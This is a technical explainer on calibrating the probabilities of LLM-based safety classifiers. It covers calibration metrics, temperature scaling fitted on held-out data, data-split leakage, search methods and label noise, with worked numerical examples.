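# Calibrating safety-classifier probabilities: when temperature scaling is needed and when a fine-tuned model is already calibrated

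## What a safety classifier's probability means

A safety classifier, or guard model, labels a prompt or response safe or unsafe and attaches a score to the label. Developers use guards to screen what users send to a chatbot, what the chatbot sends back, or both. Most current guards are language models fine-tuned, or trained further, on labelled examples of safe and unsafe text. Software usually treats the score as the probability that the text is unsafe, P(unsafe), and blocks the text, allows it or sends it to a human reviewer depending on the score's value.

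A safety classifier is calibrated when its probabilities match how often prompts are actually unsafe. If it gives a probability of 0.9 to each of 1,000 prompts, about 900 should be unsafe. If only 600 are, the classifier may still be useful, but anyone relying on its probabilities would expect 300 too many unsafe prompts. A common fix is temperature scaling, which divides the classifier's raw scores by a single constant before converting them to probabilities.

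Calibration only makes sense for a defined event, and different guards predict different events. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) describes a guard that scores a response as it streams, giving the probability that the response so far is unsafe. *ProbGuard* (2026) instead defines its target as the probability that a response, given how it has begun, will be unsafe by the time it ends. Both guards could be calibrated and still give different probabilities for the same partial response.

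### Where the number comes from

Some guards have a classification head, a small extra layer that turns the language model's internal state into a raw score, called a logit, for each class instead of a next word. In HaloGuard 2.0, a linear layer takes the model's final hidden state at every token of the response and produces two logits, which a softmax function converts into probabilities that sum to one. The previous version, HaloGuard 1.0, generated its label as text.

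A guard that writes its verdict has no dedicated "unsafe" output, but it does compute a logit for every token in its vocabulary before it writes one. Software can pick out the logits of the two verdict tokens and renormalise over that pair. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, did this for nine guards of the 2023–24 generation, whose verdict words were pairs such as "safe" and "unsafe" or "yes" and "no". With $z_u$ for the logit of "unsafe" and $z_s$ for that of "safe":

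$$P(\text{unsafe}) = \frac{e^{z_u}}{e^{z_u}+e^{z_s}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(z_u-z_s)}} = \sigma(z), \qquad z = z_u - z_s$$

Dividing top and bottom by $e^{z_u}$ gives the middle form, which is the sigmoid function σ. For two classes, only the difference between the logits, z, matters, and it is the log-odds of "unsafe". A z of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, and a z of 2.2 gives about 0.9. The same algebra covers a two-class head, such as the image and text guard in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026), whose output is the sigmoid of a "harmful" score minus a "safe" score. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) also uses a sigmoid. Its LLaDA-Guard measures how well the text fits the hypotheses "unsafe" and "safe", and z is the difference between the two log-likelihoods. Reading σ(z) as a probability in that design assumes that safe and unsafe items are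 equally common.

Renormalising discards the total probability the model gave to the two labels. If a model puts 3% of its probability on "unsafe", 1% on "safe" and 96% on unrelated tokens, the renormalised P(unsafe) is 0.75, the same as if it had put 75% on "unsafe" and 25% on "safe". P(unsafe) can also change with the wording of the prompt. *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification* (Weng, Li and Martin, 2026) tested 15 equivalent wordings of the instruction on seven general vision-language models, none of them a dedicated guard. The standard deviation of an item's P(unsafe) across the wordings averaged 0.16 to 0.30, depending on the model and benchmark. A calibration result for a general model prompted this way is therefore specific to the prompt template used.

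The guards in *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) can answer "safe", "controversial" or "unsafe". Strict mode counts controversial items as unsafe and loose mode counts them as safe, so one output has two defensible values of P(unsafe). When a guard writes out its reasoning before its verdict, its verdict scores may have almost no intermediate values. Na examined a reasoning guard with 3 billion parameters and found that 99.8% of its verdict scores were at zero or one, so moving the threshold between those values would change almost no verdicts.

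The remaining option is to ask the model to state its confidence. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) asked six general-purpose language models for a verdict on each item and a confidence from 1 to 10, and also recorded the token probabilities. The stated confidence was closer than the token probabilities to the models' actual accuracy for all six models, but it was coarser and worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. This result may not generalise. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) notes that earlier comparisons of the two signals reached opposite conclusions, and shows that which signal does better can depend on the method of measurement, even when the answers are the same. Stated confidence is sometimes the only option because the provider hides the token probabilities, as with one commercial model in Hu's test.

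When a classifier writes its confidence as text, the number normally refers to the chosen label, so "safe, 80%" means P(unsafe) = 0.2. *ConfTuner* (2025) points out that "Confidence: 80%" is a string of tokens and not a numeric output, so the usual training losses for probabilities do not apply to it directly. Temperature scaling also cannot change a written 100%, because that corresponds to infinite log-odds, which remain infinite when divided by the temperature.

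### Two meanings of "calibrated"

The first definition concerns P(unsafe). Write Y = 1 for an item that is truly unsafe. A guard is calibrated in this sense if, for every value p,

$$\Pr(Y=1 \mid P(\text{unsafe})=p) = p$$

The second definition of calibration uses confidence, the probability of the guard's predicted label. With two classes, confidence is the larger of P(unsafe) and 1 − P(unsafe), so it is never below 0.5. Under this definition, a share c of the predictions with confidence c should be correct. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017), which made temperature scaling popular, uses this definition.

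$$\Pr(\text{label correct} \mid \text{confidence}=c) = c$$

With two classes, the first property implies the second, but not the reverse, because confidence pools the items a guard flagged with the items it passed, and errors in opposite directions can cancel. *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions* (Gupta and Ramdas, 2021) gives an example of a classifier that assigns confidence 0.6 to everything. Half the time it predicts one class and is right 20% of the time; otherwise it predicts another and is always right. Its overall accuracy is 60%, so it is perfectly calibrated for confidence, even though 0.6 is far from the accuracy of either prediction.

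The first definition matters to anyone who responds differently to "unsafe" and "safe". Much of the published evidence on guards, including the audit by Liu and colleagues, uses the second, so it is worth checking which definition a claim uses.

### Measuring the gap: ten items

The table shows an invented guard's results on ten items. The guard labels an item unsafe when P(unsafe) is above 0.5. The last two columns give each item's contribution to the Brier score and to the negative log-likelihood, both defined below.

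| Item | Truth | Logit z | P(unsafe) | Label and confidence | Squared error | −log of the true label's probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | unsafe | 2.20 | 0.90 | unsafe, 0.90 | 0.010 | 0.11 |
| 2 | unsafe | 1.73 | 0.85 | unsafe, 0.85 | 0.023 | 0.16 |
| 3 | unsafe | 1.39 | 0.80 | unsafe, 0.80 | 0.040 | 0.22 |
| 4 | safe | 1.10 | 0.75 | unsafe, 0.75 | 0.563 | 1.39 |
| 5 | safe | 0.85 | 0.70 | unsafe, 0.70 | 0.490 | 1.20 |
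| 6 | safe | −0.85 | 0.30 | safe, 0.70 | 0.090 | 0.36 |
| 7 | safe | −1.10 | 0.25 | safe, 0.75 | 0.063 | 0.29 |
| 8 | safe | −1.39 | 0.20 | safe, 0.80 | 0.040 | 0.22 |
| 9 | safe | −1.73 | 0.15 | safe, 0.85 | 0.023 | 0.16 |
| 10 | safe | −2.20 | 0.10 | safe, 0.90 | 0.010 | 0.11 |

A reliability diagram groups predictions into bins and plots the observed frequency of unsafe items in each bin against the average P(unsafe). If the guard is calibrated, the points lie on the diagonal. Here, two bins split the predictions at 0.5. In the upper bin, the average P(unsafe) is 0.80, but only three of the five items (0.60) are unsafe. In the lower bin, the average is 0.20 and no items are unsafe. Both points are 0.20 below the diagonal, so the guard overstates risk in both bins. As Guo and colleagues caution, the plot does not show how many items each bin holds, so a point far from the diagonal may be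 based on only a few items.

Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number, the average gap weighted by bin size:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{n_m}{n}\,\bigl|\text{observed frequency}_m - \text{average stated probability}_m\bigr|$$

For P(unsafe) this gives 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.20. Now compute it for confidence with the same two bins. All ten confidences fall in the upper one, their average is 0.80, and eight of the ten labels are right, so the ECE is zero. The same guard on the same data is either 20 points out or flawless, depending on which number goes into the formula. (Narrower bins would break the perfect score for confidence, though with ten items they would mostly be measuring noise.)

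The Brier score is the mean squared difference between P(unsafe) and the outcome, coded 1 for unsafe and 0 for safe. Here it is 0.135. Negative log-likelihood (NLL) is the average of minus the logarithm of the probability the guard gave to the true label:

$$\text{NLL} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\bigl[y_i \log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\bigr]$$

The NLL for the table is 0.42. Model developers call this quantity cross-entropy when they use it as a training loss. NLL and the Brier score differ most on confident mistakes. If the guard had given item 4 a P(unsafe) of 0.99, its squared error would have risen from 0.56 to 0.98, close to the maximum of 1, while its log term, which has no upper limit, would have risen from 1.39 to 4.61. The same difference appears in Lek and colleagues' comparison of real guards, where two older ones, Llama Guard 4 and the 9-billion-parameter ShieldGemma, have similar Brier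 scores (0.127 and 0.119) but NLLs of 1.69 and 0.40.

NLL and the Brier score are both proper scoring rules, which means the expected loss is lowest when the stated probability is the true one. If an item has a true 0.6 chance of being unsafe, a guard that gives 0.6 has an expected NLL of 0.67, and one that gives 0.8 has an expected NLL of 0.78. The expected Brier score also rises, from 0.24 to 0.28. ECE lacks this property. A guard that ignored its input and gave 0.3 to all ten items would have an ECE of zero, since three in ten are unsafe. Its Brier score would be 0.21 and its NLL 0.61, both worse than those of the miscalibrated guard in the table.

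Proper scores have their own drawback, which is that they reward telling items apart as well as calibration. A lower NLL for guard A than for guard B does not prove that A is the better calibrated. The comparison is cleaner for a single guard before and after a temperature. A temperature T is a positive number that divides the logit:

$$P_T(\text{unsafe}) = \sigma(z/T)$$

At T = 2, item 1's logit falls from 2.20 to 1.10 and its probability from 0.90 to 0.75. Values of T above 1 move every probability towards 0.5, and values below 1 move each one towards 0 or 1. The items stay in the same order and on the same side of 0.5, so any change in NLL comes from the probabilities alone. Developers choose the T that minimises NLL on held-out labelled data.

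### Labels, ranking and probabilities

The guard in the table gets two labels wrong out of ten. It ranks the items perfectly by risk, with every unsafe item scoring above every safe one, and a threshold of 0.78 would remove both errors. Its probabilities are 20 percentage points too high on average. A guard can have good labels, good ranking or good probabilities without having all three. For example, a guard that gave 0.51 to every unsafe item and 0.49 to every safe one would label and rank them all correctly, but its probabilities would be nearly useless.

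Accuracy and F1 (which combines the share of flags that are right with the share of unsafe items caught) measure how well a classifier labels items at one threshold. AUROC, the chance that a random unsafe item scores higher than a random safe one, and AUPRC, the area under the precision–recall curve, measure ranking across all thresholds. None of these metrics measures calibration. Lek and colleagues compared thirteen guard models on public safety benchmarks, and the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard had the best average AUPRC, 94.06 out of 100. Its average expected calibration error (ECE) was 13.8%, against 8.8% for LLaDA-Guard, whose AUPRC was slightly lower.

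Some of that gap may have little to do with overconfidence. Lek and colleagues ran Qwen3Guard in strict mode, and one of its worst ECE figures, 27%, came from the OpenAI Moderation benchmark. The Qwen Team reports an F1 on that benchmark of 68.8 in strict mode and 81.3 in loose mode. If the benchmark's annotators counted many "controversial" items as safe, strict mode will overstate risk there even if the logits are well scaled.

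A predictor can also have a low ECE without distinguishing safe items from unsafe ones. Weng and colleagues tested a constant prediction of 0.403, the share of unsafe items in their training data, on a test split where the share was 0.381. Its ECE was the difference, about 0.02. Averaging each model's scores across 15 reworded prompts did distinguish some items, but gave a higher ECE of 0.11. A model with a relatively low ECE can also label content poorly. Of the five general-purpose models that Hu ranked, the one with the lowest ECE missed 54% of harmful content, the highest miss rate of the five.

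### When the number matters

Calibration matters most when someone derives a threshold from costs. If a false alarm costs $C_f$ and a missed unsafe item costs $C_m$, blocking has an expected cost of $(1-p)\,C_f$ and allowing has an expected cost of $p\,C_m$. Blocking is cheaper when

$$p > \frac{C_f}{C_f + C_m}$$

If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the guard should block any item whose probability of being unsafe is above 1/11, or about 0.09. In the table, this rule blocks all ten items, including five safe ones that the guard correctly ranked lowest. The threshold is calculated correctly, but the guard's probabilities are too high.

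Thresholds can also be chosen by trial and error on labelled data, and then calibration matters much less. HaloGuard 2.0 stops a response when one token scores at least 0.975 or two in a row score at least 0.70. Lenin and colleagues found those values by a grid search for the best F1 on their benchmarks. For the thresholds to work, the scores in use must behave like the scores in the search, but they do not have to be accurate probabilities.

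Some rules for escalating cases to a reviewer depend only on the order of the probabilities, while others depend on their values. Na had his guard decline the half of cases where its confidence was lowest, and the error rate fell from 17.2% to 5.5% on the rest. Temperature scaling would not change which cases that rule selects, because it preserves the order of the confidences. It could change which cases are selected by a rule such as "review everything between 0.2 and 0.8", which uses the values. Workload planning also depends on the values. The ten probabilities in the table add up to 5.0, so a manager would expect five unsafe items when there are three.

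The third use of a probability is to combine it with other signals. Guo and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that should rely more on its other sensors when its pedestrian detector has low confidence. Suppose two guards supply independent evidence, and safe and unsafe items are equally common, so their log-odds can be added. One guard gives 0.2, and the other gives 0.99 in cases where 0.8 would be right. Adding their log-odds gives a combined probability of 0.96, whereas calibrated inputs would have given 0.5. The overconfident guard determines the result even if it is the worse of the two.

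A developer who uses only the guard's default label may not need calibration. With two classes and a cut-off at 0.5, temperature scaling cannot change any decision, so it would be more useful to work on reducing the guard's false alarms and misses.

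## Fitting a temperature on held-out data

Guo and colleagues tested temperature scaling on image and text classifiers in 2017. It cut the ECE of a 110-layer image classifier with 100 classes from 16.5% to 1.3%. The model most similar to a guard model in their tests was a two-class classifier of film reviews, whose ECE fell from 6.6% to 1.8%. Scaling had almost nothing to correct in a news classifier that started at 0.85%, and its ECE ended at 0.91%.

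Guo and colleagues knew of no earlier use of temperature scaling for calibration. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, trace it to the statistician D. R. Cox, who in 1958 fitted the same single multiplier to check the probabilities of two-class models. They also distinguish temperature scaling from a chatbot's "temperature" setting, which controls how randomly the chatbot picks its words. Both divide logits in the same way, but users adjust the chatbot setting by feel, while a calibration temperature comes from labelled data.

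### The procedure

1. Before training, divide the labelled data into four parts: one for training, one for choosing the checkpoint and other settings, one for fitting the temperature (the calibration split) and one for reporting results (the test split).
2. Put every version of an item in the same part. Versions include paraphrases, translations and different jailbreak templates wrapped around one harmful request.
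3. Train the guard and choose the checkpoint. Run it on the calibration split with the prompt template and numerical precision it will have in use, and save the logits of both labels at full precision.
4. Find the T that minimises NLL on the calibration split.
5. Freeze T, and store it with the checkpoint and the template.
6. Run the guard on the test split and report NLL, Brier score and ECE at T = 1 and at the fitted T.

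*Lev-3B* (Betthauser, Liu and colleagues, 2026) follows much the same plan, although its model classifies computer logs and is not a guard. It uses four separate pools of data and stores each prediction with its raw logits, the correct label, the item's group, the checkpoint version and a code for the input format. These records are useful because a temperature is fitted to one checkpoint and one template. Further training, a new template or compression of the model changes the logits, so the old T may no longer fit.

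Freezing T also rules out using test results to choose between the raw and scaled probabilities. In *Releasing the Inner Jev*, Geuter, Cheng and Alvarez-Melis (2026) deliberately chose this way for the rival systems in a comparison of general decision models, which return a probability for each of several listed answers. They scored each rival's original and recalibrated probabilities on their validation set and reported the better result. They acknowledge that this favours the rivals, and it is a reasonable way to treat a baseline. But a developer who did the same for their own guard would be fitting to the test data.

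### The loss and its slope

The algebra is simplest in terms of b = 1/T. Take an item with log-odds z and label y, where y is 1 for unsafe and 0 for safe. Its scaled probability is p = σ(bz). Its loss is −log p if it is unsafe and −log(1 − p) if it is safe, and substituting the sigmoid turns both cases into one expression:

$$\ell(b) = \log\bigl(1+e^{bz}\bigr) - y\,bz$$

Let L(b) be the average of this loss over the n items of the calibration split. Its first and second derivatives are

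$$L'(b) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i z_i\,(p_i - y_i), \qquad L''(b) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i z_i^2\,p_i(1-p_i)$$

The slope is the mean of z(p − y), and the best b makes it zero. The guard's confidence c is the larger of p and 1 − p. An item the guard labels correctly contributes −|z|(1 − c) to the slope, and an item it gets wrong contributes +|z|c. Correct labels therefore push b up, which sharpens the probabilities, while mistakes push b down and soften them. At the best T these contributions cancel, so average confidence equals accuracy when both are weighted by |z|.

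The second derivative is never negative, so the loss is convex in b. Mattei and Loureiro prove this for any number of classes. As b rises, the loss falls to a single minimum and then climbs, so a search can't get stuck in a false minimum. As a function of T, the loss still has only one minimum, because switching from b to 1/b only stretches and reverses the horizontal axis, but it is not convex everywhere.

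Fitting a temperature adjusts the classifier's confidence in its labels and can leave P(unsafe) biased. The guard scored on ten items in the previous section's table overstates P(unsafe) by 20 percentage points on average, but its best T is 0.81, which makes its probabilities more extreme. Its two mistakes have small values of |z| and its most confident labels are all correct, so raising every confidence reduces the loss slightly, from 0.422 to 0.415. The average P(unsafe) stays at 0.50, although only 30% of the items are unsafe.

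Fitting gives no finite, positive T in two situations. If the guard labels every calibration item correctly, each item's loss keeps falling as b grows, so b goes to infinity and T to zero. If the correctly labeled items account for less than half of the total |z|, the loss is lowest at b = 0, which means an infinite T and a probability of 0.5 for every item. Few guards are that bad, so a developer who gets this second result should first check whether they have swapped the "safe" and "unsafe" logits.

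### One hundred items at 0.99

Suppose a guard labels 100 calibration items, gives each label a confidence of 0.99 and gets 90 of them right. Every item has |z| = ln(0.99/0.01) = ln 99, or about 4.60. Since |z| is the same throughout, the slope is zero when confidence equals accuracy:

$$\sigma(b\ln 99) = 0.9 \;\Rightarrow\; b\ln 99 = \ln 9 \;\Rightarrow\; T = \frac{\ln 99}{\ln 9} = 2.09$$

| T | Confidence after scaling | NLL |
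|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.990 | 0.470 |
| 1.2 | 0.979 | 0.404 |
| 1.5 | 0.955 | 0.352 |
| 2.0 | 0.909 | 0.326 |
| 2.09 | 0.900 | 0.325 |
| 3.0 | 0.822 | 0.349 |

The ten mistakes account for 0.461 of the original NLL of 0.470. Scaling halves their contribution to 0.230 but raises that of the 90 correct labels from 0.009 to 0.095. NLL changes little near its minimum at T = 2.09, so T = 2.0 gives almost the same NLL and leaves the guard about one percentage point overconfident.

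### Why the data must be held out

If the developer fits T on the training data, the same guard may appear to need no correction. Suppose it gets 99% of its training items right, again with a confidence of 0.99. The formula gives ln 99 / ln 99 = 1, and the developer ships a guard that has 99% confidence but is right 90% of the time on new items. According to Guo and colleagues, this overconfidence arises because a network that already classifies nearly all of its training examples correctly can lower its training NLL further only by becoming more confident. Fine-tuning with cross-entropy also minimises the same quantity as the temperature fit, and the network can scale its own logits during training, so by the end a temperature can usually do little to improve the fit on the training items, even if it would help on new ones.

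Reusing the split on which the developer chose the checkpoint causes a smaller error of the same kind. If 20 checkpoints were all truly 90% accurate and were compared on 1,000 items, chance alone would spread their measured accuracies with a standard deviation of just under one point. If their mistakes were also independent, the best of the 20 would score about 91.8% on average. With the confidences of the example above, fitting on those same items gives T = 1.90 instead of the correct 2.09, and the guard's confidence on new items averages 91.8% although its accuracy is 90%. Real checkpoints from a single run share most of their mistakes, so the bias would be smaller in practice.

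Published practice is looser than the four-way division. Guo and colleagues allow developers to calibrate on the set they used for tuning hyperparameters. *Beveridge* (Jothi, 2026) presents general decision models that can also classify requests as safe or unsafe, and appears to use one validation mix both to pick the checkpoint and to fit the temperatures. *Small Heads, Strong Decisions* (Rastogi, 2026) compares designs for the same type of model. It reserves every fifth validation row for calibration and keeps those rows out of training and the reported results, but it also uses them to help select learning rates and the positions at which the model reads out its answer.

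This probably did little harm. Jothi's larger model was selected from about seven checkpoints scored on 1,500 questions, which would bias measured accuracy by roughly one point at most. The bias is a bigger concern when a team compares dozens of runs on a few hundred items, which is easy to do when human safety labels are expensive and few. If there are too few labels to split four ways, keeping the test split clean matters most, because it will at least reveal a badly fitted T.

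### Keeping versions of an item together

A random split is not enough when a dataset contains variants of the same request. Safety datasets often do, because their builders expand a few hundred harmful requests by rewording them, translating them or wrapping them in jailbreak templates. If one version of a request is in the training data and another is in the calibration split, the classifier has in effect been trained on the calibration item.

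The guard in the earlier example is right on 99% of familiar items and 90% of new ones, and its confidence is always 0.99. If 30% of its calibration split consists of reworded training items, its accuracy there is 92.7% and the best T is 1.81. With that T, its confidence on new requests will be 92.7%, but its accuracy will be 90%. Leakage between the calibration and test splits is harder to notice. It makes the test result look better than it should, because T is partly being tested on items it was fitted on.

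It is not always obvious which examples to group together when splitting the data. Betthauser and colleagues point out that splitting computer logs by machine can leave one cluster-wide failure on both sides of the split, since many machines record the same event. The equivalent mistake with a guard would be to group examples by the original request but not by the jailbreak template. The guard may have learned to recognise the template, in which case a new request inside an old template is not really new. Turns from one conversation, a prompt and its response, and versions of one streamed response cut off at successive points also belong together.

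Jothi removed training texts that shared at least half of their 13-word sequences with any test text. This check finds copies but can miss a good paraphrase, which may share no 13-word sequence with its original. Jothi also kept each family of near-identical cases from being split between the training and evaluation data. Dataset builders can avoid most of this work by recording which source item each variant came from when they create it.

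Geuter and colleagues go further and fit their temperatures on task families absent from training. For a guard, this would mean calibrating on attack types or harm categories absent from its training data. The resulting T will often be higher than one fitted on familiar material, because models tend to make more confident mistakes on unfamiliar tasks. The right T depends on how much of the guard's traffic will be unfamiliar, which a later section discusses.

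### Searching for T

With the logits saved, trying a value of T means recomputing one sigmoid per item, and the guard does not have to run again. Jothi tries eight values: 0.5, 0.7, 0.85, 1.0, 1.2, 1.5, 2.0 and 3.0. Betthauser and colleagues try 121 values from 0.25 to 4, spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale:

$$T_j = \exp\!\left(\log 0.25 + \tfrac{j}{120}\log 16\right), \qquad j = 0, 1, \dots, 120$$

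Each value is about 2.3% larger than the one before, and the middle one is exactly 1, so the search can leave the logits unchanged. Logarithmic spacing is suitable because temperature scaling divides the logits by T. Raising T from 0.5 to 1 halves every scaled logit, and so does raising it from 2 to 4, so both ranges should have the same number of grid points.

Neighbouring values in the eight-value grid differ by about 20% around 1 but by 50% between 2.0 and 3.0. This wide gap does no harm in the example with 90 correct labels, because the best value, 2.09, happens to be close to 2.0. If the guard had got 87 right, the best value would be 2.42, and the NLL would be almost the same at 2.0 (0.3945) as at 3.0 (0.3948). The grid search would select 2.0, leaving the guard overconfident by four percentage points.

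| Search | T with 90 of 100 correct | T with 87 of 100 correct | Confidence in the second case (accuracy 0.870) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight values, as in Jothi | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.909 |
| 121 values, as in Betthauser and colleagues | 2.09 | 2.41 | 0.871 |
| Continuous | 2.09 | 2.42 | 0.870 |

The temperatures Jothi selected all lie between 1.0 and 1.5, where the grid is finer, so the wide gap at the top did not matter for those models. The selected temperatures are still rounded to the grid, so a reported T of 1.0 means only that the best value is between 0.85 and 1.2. This is because the loss has a single minimum, which must lie between the grid values on either side of the best one.

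If a grid search selects the first or last value, the best temperature may lie outside the grid, so it is worth widening the grid and searching again. This is most likely to happen with a general-purpose model that is prompted to act as a guard without being trained for the task. Geuter and colleagues fitted temperatures to Gemma 4 31B, a general-purpose language model, before training it on decisions. The fitted values were 6.0 for multiple-choice questions and 7.2 for yes/no questions, both beyond the upper limits of the eight-value grid (3.0) and the 121-value grid (4). A temperature of 7.2 lowers a raw confidence of 0.999 to 0.72, while a temperature of 4 lowers it only to 0.85 and a temperature of 3 to 0.91.

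Continuous optimisation avoids the spacing problem and is fast. Guo and colleagues reported that a standard solver found the best temperature in ten iterations, which took a fraction of a second on 2017 hardware. Mattei and Loureiro list several suitable algorithms, including bisection, which uses only the slope formula. Bisection starts from a low and a high value of b, computes the mean of z(p − y) at the midpoint, keeps the lower half of the range if the mean is positive and the upper half if it is negative, and repeats. The Python library scikit-learn now includes temperature scaling, which it fits with a similar one-dimensional search.

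Rastogi uses the L-BFGS optimiser to fit log T, so T stays positive, and restricts T to between 0.05 and 20. A fitted value of exactly 0.05 or 20 is as suspect as one at the end of a grid.

A developer must also decide how many temperatures to fit. Betthauser and colleagues use one for two quite different tasks. Jothi fits one for each type of question, as do Geuter and colleagues. Rastogi fits a general temperature, then multiplies it by a relative temperature for each question type that has at least ten calibration questions. Similarly, a guard that screens both prompts and responses could have one temperature for each. But ten questions are very few. A guard that is wrong on 5% of items has a 60% chance of making no mistakes on ten of them, and without a mistake the best T is zero. Rastogi reduces this problem by restricting the relative temperature to between 0.5 and 5.

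### Why NLL is a better target than ECE

Many developers report ECE, but minimising it can be a poor way to choose T, because probabilities that carry almost no information can score as well as useful ones. In the example above, suppose that half of the 100 items are unsafe, and that the guard flags 50 and passes 50, with 45 correct in each group. At T = 40, every P(unsafe) is either 0.47 or 0.53. With 15 bins of equal width, the number that Guo and colleagues use, all 100 items fall in the middle bin. The average P(unsafe) there is 0.5 and so is the share of unsafe items, so the ECE for P(unsafe) is zero. It is also zero at the fitted T of 2.09, but NLL is 0.325 at that temperature and 0.649 at T = 40.

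With ten bins, the ECE at T = 40 changes to 0.37 for the same guard and data, because a boundary at 0.5 now puts the flagged and passed items in separate bins. ECE also jumps whenever a small change in T moves an item across a boundary, so a search can find several local minima that depend on where the boundaries are. NLL uses no bins and has one minimum.

NLL, unlike ECE, is also a proper scoring rule. Mattei and Loureiro add that as the calibration split grows, the fitted temperature approaches the one that brings the model's probabilities closest to the true ones, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence (the extra log loss from using the wrong probabilities). NLL and ECE can still disagree on real data. On one of the log sources used to train Betthauser and colleagues' model, the fitted temperature lowered NLL from 0.0189 to 0.0173 but raised ECE from 0.0046 to 0.0070. Both changes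 are tiny, and an ECE increase of that size is not a good reason to discard the fitted temperature.

A more serious alternative is to choose the T at which average confidence equals accuracy. Mattei and Loureiro describe this method, expectation consistency, and cite earlier work that found it competitive with NLL and better on some synthetic tasks. Unlike NLL, it counts all items equally instead of weighting them by |z|. When every item has the same confidence, as in the 0.99 example, both methods give the same T. For the ten-item guard, average confidence and accuracy are both 0.80, so expectation consistency leaves T at 1, while NLL gives 0.81. Expectation consistency is therefore less sensitive to a few extreme mistakes, which helps if they are labelling errors but hurts if they are real.

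### Rounded and clipped probabilities

A developer who has probabilities but no logits can often still fit a temperature. Mattei and Loureiro show that dividing log-probabilities by T gives the same result as dividing logits. For two classes, z = ln(p/(1 − p)) recovers the log-odds. This works only if the probabilities have enough digits, because small differences near 0 and 1 correspond to large differences in log-odds. A probability stored as 0.99 could have been anything from 0.985 to 0.995, or log-odds from 4.2 to 5.3. One stored as 1.00 could have been anything above 0.995, and converting it gives infinity.

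The model's software can also round probabilities. Many language models run in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format with about two or three significant digits. The largest bfloat16 number below 1 is 0.996, so software that computes P(unsafe) in this format will turn every log-odds above about 6.2 into a probability of exactly 1. Saving the two logits as 32-bit numbers before the softmax avoids this. Rastogi runs the language model in bfloat16 but computes the final scores at 32 bits, and Betthauser and colleagues calculate their scores only from saved logits or unrounded probabilities.

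Temperature scaling cannot change a probability of exactly 0 or 1. If a guard gives probability 0 to the true label, its NLL is infinite at every T. Software usually replaces 0 with a small floor to keep the NLL finite, but the fitted T then depends on the floor. Suppose a guard reports exactly 1.00 for 100 labels and 90 are right. A floor of one in a million gives T = 6.3, and a floor of one in a trillion gives T = 12.6. Either way, those items end up at 0.9. But the same inflated T also divides the logits of any other items, which pushes accurate, moderate probabilities towards 0.5.

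Betthauser and colleagues ran into this problem with OpenAI Decisions, a hosted decision model, on a task with 130 possible answers. In one test, the model gave the correct answer a probability of zero on 18 of 178 records. Its NLL was 4.91, slightly worse than the 4.87 it would have scored by giving all 130 answers equal probability. Yet its ECE was 0.118, lower than that of any other hosted model in the comparison, so ECE alone would not have revealed the zeros.

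Fitting a temperature requires the model's probabilities from before any serving code deliberately changes them. The serving code for Geuter and colleagues' released models moves any yes/no probability between 0.2 and 0.8 to 0.199 or 0.801, whichever is nearer, so the user sees 0.51 as 0.801. If a developer later tried to refit the temperature from logged outputs, every uncertain answer would have log-odds of either −1.39 or +1.39.

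### Disputed labels

Annotators often disagree about whether a text is unsafe, and the usual practice is to keep only the majority label. Suppose 70% of annotators would call each of 100 prompts unsafe, and the guard accurately reflects this by giving each prompt a P(unsafe) of 0.7. The majority label is "unsafe" for all 100, so the guard's predictions all count as correct, and fitting a temperature to these labels drives T towards zero and P(unsafe) towards 1. The guard's probabilities then no longer show how much annotators disagree.

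The derivation also works if y is a fraction. If y = 0.7 and the guard predicts 0.7, the slope at T = 1 is the mean of z(0.7 − 0.7), which is zero, so the guard's probabilities don't change. Rastogi fits to such soft labels so that sources whose annotators disagree don't push the temperature towards overconfidence. That calibration code is based on a recipe that uses a single correct answer per question.

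A guard fitted to soft labels estimates the share of annotators who would call the text unsafe, while one fitted to majority labels estimates the probability that the majority would. A platform that sends appeals to a panel may want the majority estimate. Soft labels need several annotators per item, since one person's vote is always 0 or 1. With many items, fitting T to single votes from randomly chosen annotators still gives the right value, but with more noise.

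Wrong labels have the opposite effect. Suppose a perfect guard has 0.999 confidence in every label it predicts, but 5% of the labels in the calibration split are mistaken. The guard would seem to be right 95% of the time, so the best T would be ln 999 / ln 19, or 2.35, and the fit would lower the guard's confidence even though it made no mistakes. Because each apparent mistake counts in proportion to |z|, a few mislabelled items with extreme logits can cause most of the distortion in T. It is therefore worth spending an hour reading the guard's most confident "errors" before fitting.

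### Temperatures below 1

A fitted T below 1 makes the guard more confident. This may be correct, since some guards are underconfident, but it may also mean that the calibration split contains too few mistakes. A guard that is wrong on 2% of items has a 45% chance of making no mistakes on 40 of them. Log loss then keeps falling as T approaches zero, so the search returns the lower limit the developer set. At a limit of 0.25, a confidence of 0.95 becomes 0.99999, and a mistake made at that confidence has a log loss of 11.8 instead of 3.0.

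Mattei and Loureiro suggest either requiring b ≤ 1, so that scaling can never raise confidence, or regularising the fit slightly, for instance with a form of Laplace smoothing. The simplest form adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, so 40 correct labels out of 40 count as 41 out of 42. For a guard that always gives 0.95, T would then be 0.79 instead of zero.

Geuter and colleagues use the first remedy in their released models, keeping every temperature at 1 or above. Because the loss rises as the temperature moves away from its best value in either direction, raising a fitted value of 0.8 to 1 gives the same result as searching only among values of 1 and above. The rule is easy to apply and protects against a calibration split on which the model happens to do unusually well.

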